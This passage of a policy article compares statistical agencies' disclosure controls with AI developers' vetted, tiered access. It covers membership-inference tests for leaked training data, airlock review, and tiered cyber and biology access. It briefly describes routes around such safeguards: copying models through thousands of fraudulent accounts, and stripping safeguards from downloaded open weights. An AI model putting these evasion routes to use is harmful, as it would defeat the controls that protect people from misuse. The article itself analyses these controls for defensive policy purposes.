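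Their worked example is a test on 1,000 training records that wrongly flags one record in a thousand, so the tester should expect about one flag even if the model leaks nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more only 1.9% of the time, so the tester needs at least four to conclude that the model leaks. The quality of the attack determines how many people must be exposed before the test reliably produces four flags.

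| Share of exposed records that the attack recognises | Exposed records needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 7 |
| 50% | about 14 |
| 10% | about 68 |

These figures treat the exposed records as a random share of the data. If the number of exposed records is fixed and the attack never misses, four are enough. In either case, several people could still be exposed after a clean result, while the guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for each person.

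A larger test doesn't solve this. With 100,000 records and a perfect attack, the smallest exposed share the test can detect is much lower, at 0.036%, but that is still about 36 people.

A developer can measure how sensitive a test is by planting artificial records in the training data and counting how many the attack finds. If the attack misses the planted records, its failure to find real ones means little. The test is still informative only if the records of real people at risk resemble the planted ones. A formal guarantee such as VaultGemma's doesn't depend on that resemblance, but providing it makes the model less accurate.

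Brännvall and colleagues want the tests done in an "airlock", where staff review a model before it leaves the secure environment. Staff still have the original data there, and before training they can set aside a random part of it for comparison. Testing after release may be too late, because a company can't withdraw weights it has given out when someone invents a better attack.

### One model, two levels of access

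Developers vet users for access to hazardous knowledge, but they have not adopted the airlock, where outputs are checked before release. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Statistical agencies similarly publish coarse tables from a file and let approved researchers work with the file itself.

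OpenAI also varies its safeguards according to the user. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and the most permissive models were for invited researchers. People without an institution could therefore get access, at least at the lower level. OpenAI's tests of its Daybreak Blue programme showed that approval can have a large effect.

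A related proposal from 2026 would sort the data used to train biological models into access tiers, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover the small part most likely to teach a model about dangerous traits, such as what helps a virus spread between people. This is closer to the agencies' practice than vetting chatbot users is, because a dataset can stay in a secure environment while approved researchers train models on it. The finished model would still need checking before it leaves that environment, and a test for leaked patient data would not show whether the model had learned to design a virus.

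Approved users still need to be checked. At a research data centre, the people who review the results work for the agency rather than the researcher's employer. Some of Anthropic's business customers, by contrast, review warnings about their own staff, and they are unlikely to report a project that their managers support.

### How well vetting fits hazardous knowledge

Vetting has two advantages over most methods that agencies use for published tables. It keeps the model useful to experts, who lose the most from refusals and general answers. It also doesn't require the developer to calculate how much a series of answers reveals, which nobody can yet do for free text. Instead, the developer has to judge people and projects, which banks, laboratories and governments have long experience doing.

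But the Five Safes protect people's records partly because an approved researcher doesn't need to take them away. An economist can study thousands of tax returns and leave with an average, but a vaccine researcher may need the detailed laboratory procedure, which is what a developer would want an airlock to stop. An output check can still catch requests unrelated to the approved project. When a request fits the project, almost all the protection comes from having approved the right person.

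The developer is also less able to vet people and deter misuse than the Census Bureau, which investigates each researcher and can rely on criminal penalties. Anthropic takes applications from organisations, which may have thousands of employees. Approved customers are bound to Anthropic mainly by contract, and the EDPB advises against relying on that kind of promise. Laws against building weapons still apply, but they may not deter someone who is already planning an attack.

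Vetting makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Brännvall and colleagues mention an AI company that found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had made over 16 million exchanges to copy its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a per-account limit would have had to be very strict to stop the copying. Creating thousands of fake biomedical institutes would be far harder than creating fake accounts, though stealing one approved user's password might not be.

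Vetted access disadvantages people without a recognised employer. The research data centres show that it is likely to leave out people outside large research universities and those who can't afford the fees or wait months for approval. For AI models, those left out might include an independent security researcher, a doctor at a small clinic or a biologist in a country where the developer has few contacts. A developer could exclude fewer of these people by asking for less proof when the risk is lower and by letting an established laboratory sponsor an outsider. It could also publish how many applicants it rejects, by country and type of institution.

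These controls don't work for a model with published weights. An agency can end a researcher's access, and Anthropic can close an account, although neither can make anyone forget what they have learned. Once people can download a model, they can run it without applying to anyone, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A developer that relies on vetting must therefore keep the weights on computers that it or a trusted partner controls.
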